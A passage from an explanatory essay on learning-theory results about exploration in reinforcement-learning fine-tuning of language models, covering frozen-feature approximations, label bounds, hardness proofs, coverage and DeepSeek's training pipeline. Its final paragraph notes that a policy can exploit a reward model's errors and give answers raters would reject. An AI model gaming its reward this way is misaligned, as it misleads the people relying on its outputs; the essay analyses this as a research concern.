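The gradient at the starting weights θ₀ doesn't change during training, so it acts as a fixed feature vector, and the fine-tuned model is approximately a linear softmax policy even if every layer is trainable.

But the number of features is now the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, XPO's bound of d²/ε² is about 5 × 10²¹ labels at ε = 0.1. The bound is informative only if a much smaller number of directions accounts for nearly all the differences between responses. The selection experiments by Tuyls and colleagues give some reason to hope so, since they used only 512 features, but they didn't test realizability.

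The approximation is also least reliable where the theorems are most informative. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy may change the log of a response's relative weight by as much as 20, which may move the model's weights too far for the formula to hold. DeepSeek-AI reports that its post-training cost more than 10% as much as pre-training, with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. A 2023 result about fine-tuning is weak evidence about runs on this scale.

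Newer theory has not removed the assumption of frozen features. Huang and colleagues still make it for their convergence guarantees, although their example of coverage collapse doesn't need it. Foster and colleagues expect their algorithms to extend to policy classes with a bounded eluder dimension, but say it is less clear how to handle realistic classes such as transformers.

Full fine-tuning also changes what proper exploration means. A larger policy class gives a proper learner more policies to sample from, so the restriction may rule out less. For example, the four-clause problem used to explain the hardness proof could be given one more feature, equal to 1 for the null response and 0 for every other response. Setting this feature's parameter to −1 multiplies the weight of the null response by exp(−1/β), reducing it to about the total weight of the clause responses. About half of the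 draws are then clause responses, and a proper learner can identify the best assignment from a few labels without searching for it.

The theorem still holds after this change, because the larger class includes problems in which the extra feature is zero for every response. But the example suggests why a deep network might avoid difficulties that a linear model faces. A network can probably learn to make one overused response less likely without first identifying which other responses are good. Foster and colleagues ask whether other training methods could produce policies that explore more easily.

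Natural tasks may also be easier than the puzzles in the hardness proof. The clauses in those puzzles conflict, so raising the probability of one good response often lowers that of another. Two correct solutions to an algebra problem often share steps, so training that makes one more likely may also make the other more likely. But a model trying to find a proof unlike any it has seen might not benefit in this way, and developers want exploration most for this kind of task.

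### Two readings of the theorems

One reading is that practitioners should work on improving the base model's coverage and on selecting responses at inference time. The best argument for this starts from the sampling lower bound, which requires no conjecture and covers every algorithm that learns about the model only by sampling from it. If a developer raises the probability of a good response from one in a million to one in a thousand, every method that has to draw such a response by chance needs a thousand times fewer draws. Selection then reduces the number of labels needed, and the saving can be very large where labels are expensive.

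DeepSeek-AI's pipeline shows one way to improve a model's coverage before reinforcement learning. The company first trains specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and search. The specialists write training data for the final model, which comes close to their performance before its own reinforcement learning begins, so that stage starts from a model that already gives good responses fairly often. But the specialists acquired much of their skill through reinforcement learning, so the example doesn't show that coverage has to come from pre-training. The theorems also don't compare the resources needed to improve the base model with those needed to draw more responses.

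The opposite view is that worst-case theorems are of little help in understanding trained networks. The best argument for it is the record of methods that are inefficient according to the theory. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant trained only on reasoning data, reached gold-medal performance on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It was trained with GRPO, which includes no deliberate search for informative responses. The hardness theorem concerns extreme accuracy on features that encode logic puzzles, and the algorithm that avoids this hardness has a guarantee too weak to use. A developer could reasonably conclude that the theorem does not predict which training runs will fail or provide a better method.

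Passive exploration should work when the base model already solves many of the training problems, so GRPO's success isn't evidence against the sampling lower bound. The advice to improve coverage is therefore better supported than any advice to abandon proper exploration. The case for selecting responses before labelling depends mainly on the price of a label, so it is strong for expert judgements and laboratory experiments but weak for answers that a program can check in a millisecond.

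### What does not follow

The theorems' lower bounds show that some problems are hard for certain learners, not that alignment is impossible. SpannerSampling solves the linear case in polynomial time when coverage is good. The theorems concern only how hard it is to optimise a given reward. They don't cover whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, or whether people can agree on what it should do.

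The results do not show that DPO or PPO fails. Foster and colleagues note that online DPO needs a number of labels polynomial in the coverage coefficient and the other quantities in the bound, so it is efficient on linear problems with good coverage. Huang and colleagues use resets to get a similar guarantee for a simplified version of PPO. If a developer's base model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, a theorem about responses that the model almost never produces gives little reason to change methods.

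A policy can also have zero regret on the learned reward and still give answers that human raters would reject. Better exploration could even help a policy exploit the reward model's errors, because exploring means trying responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.
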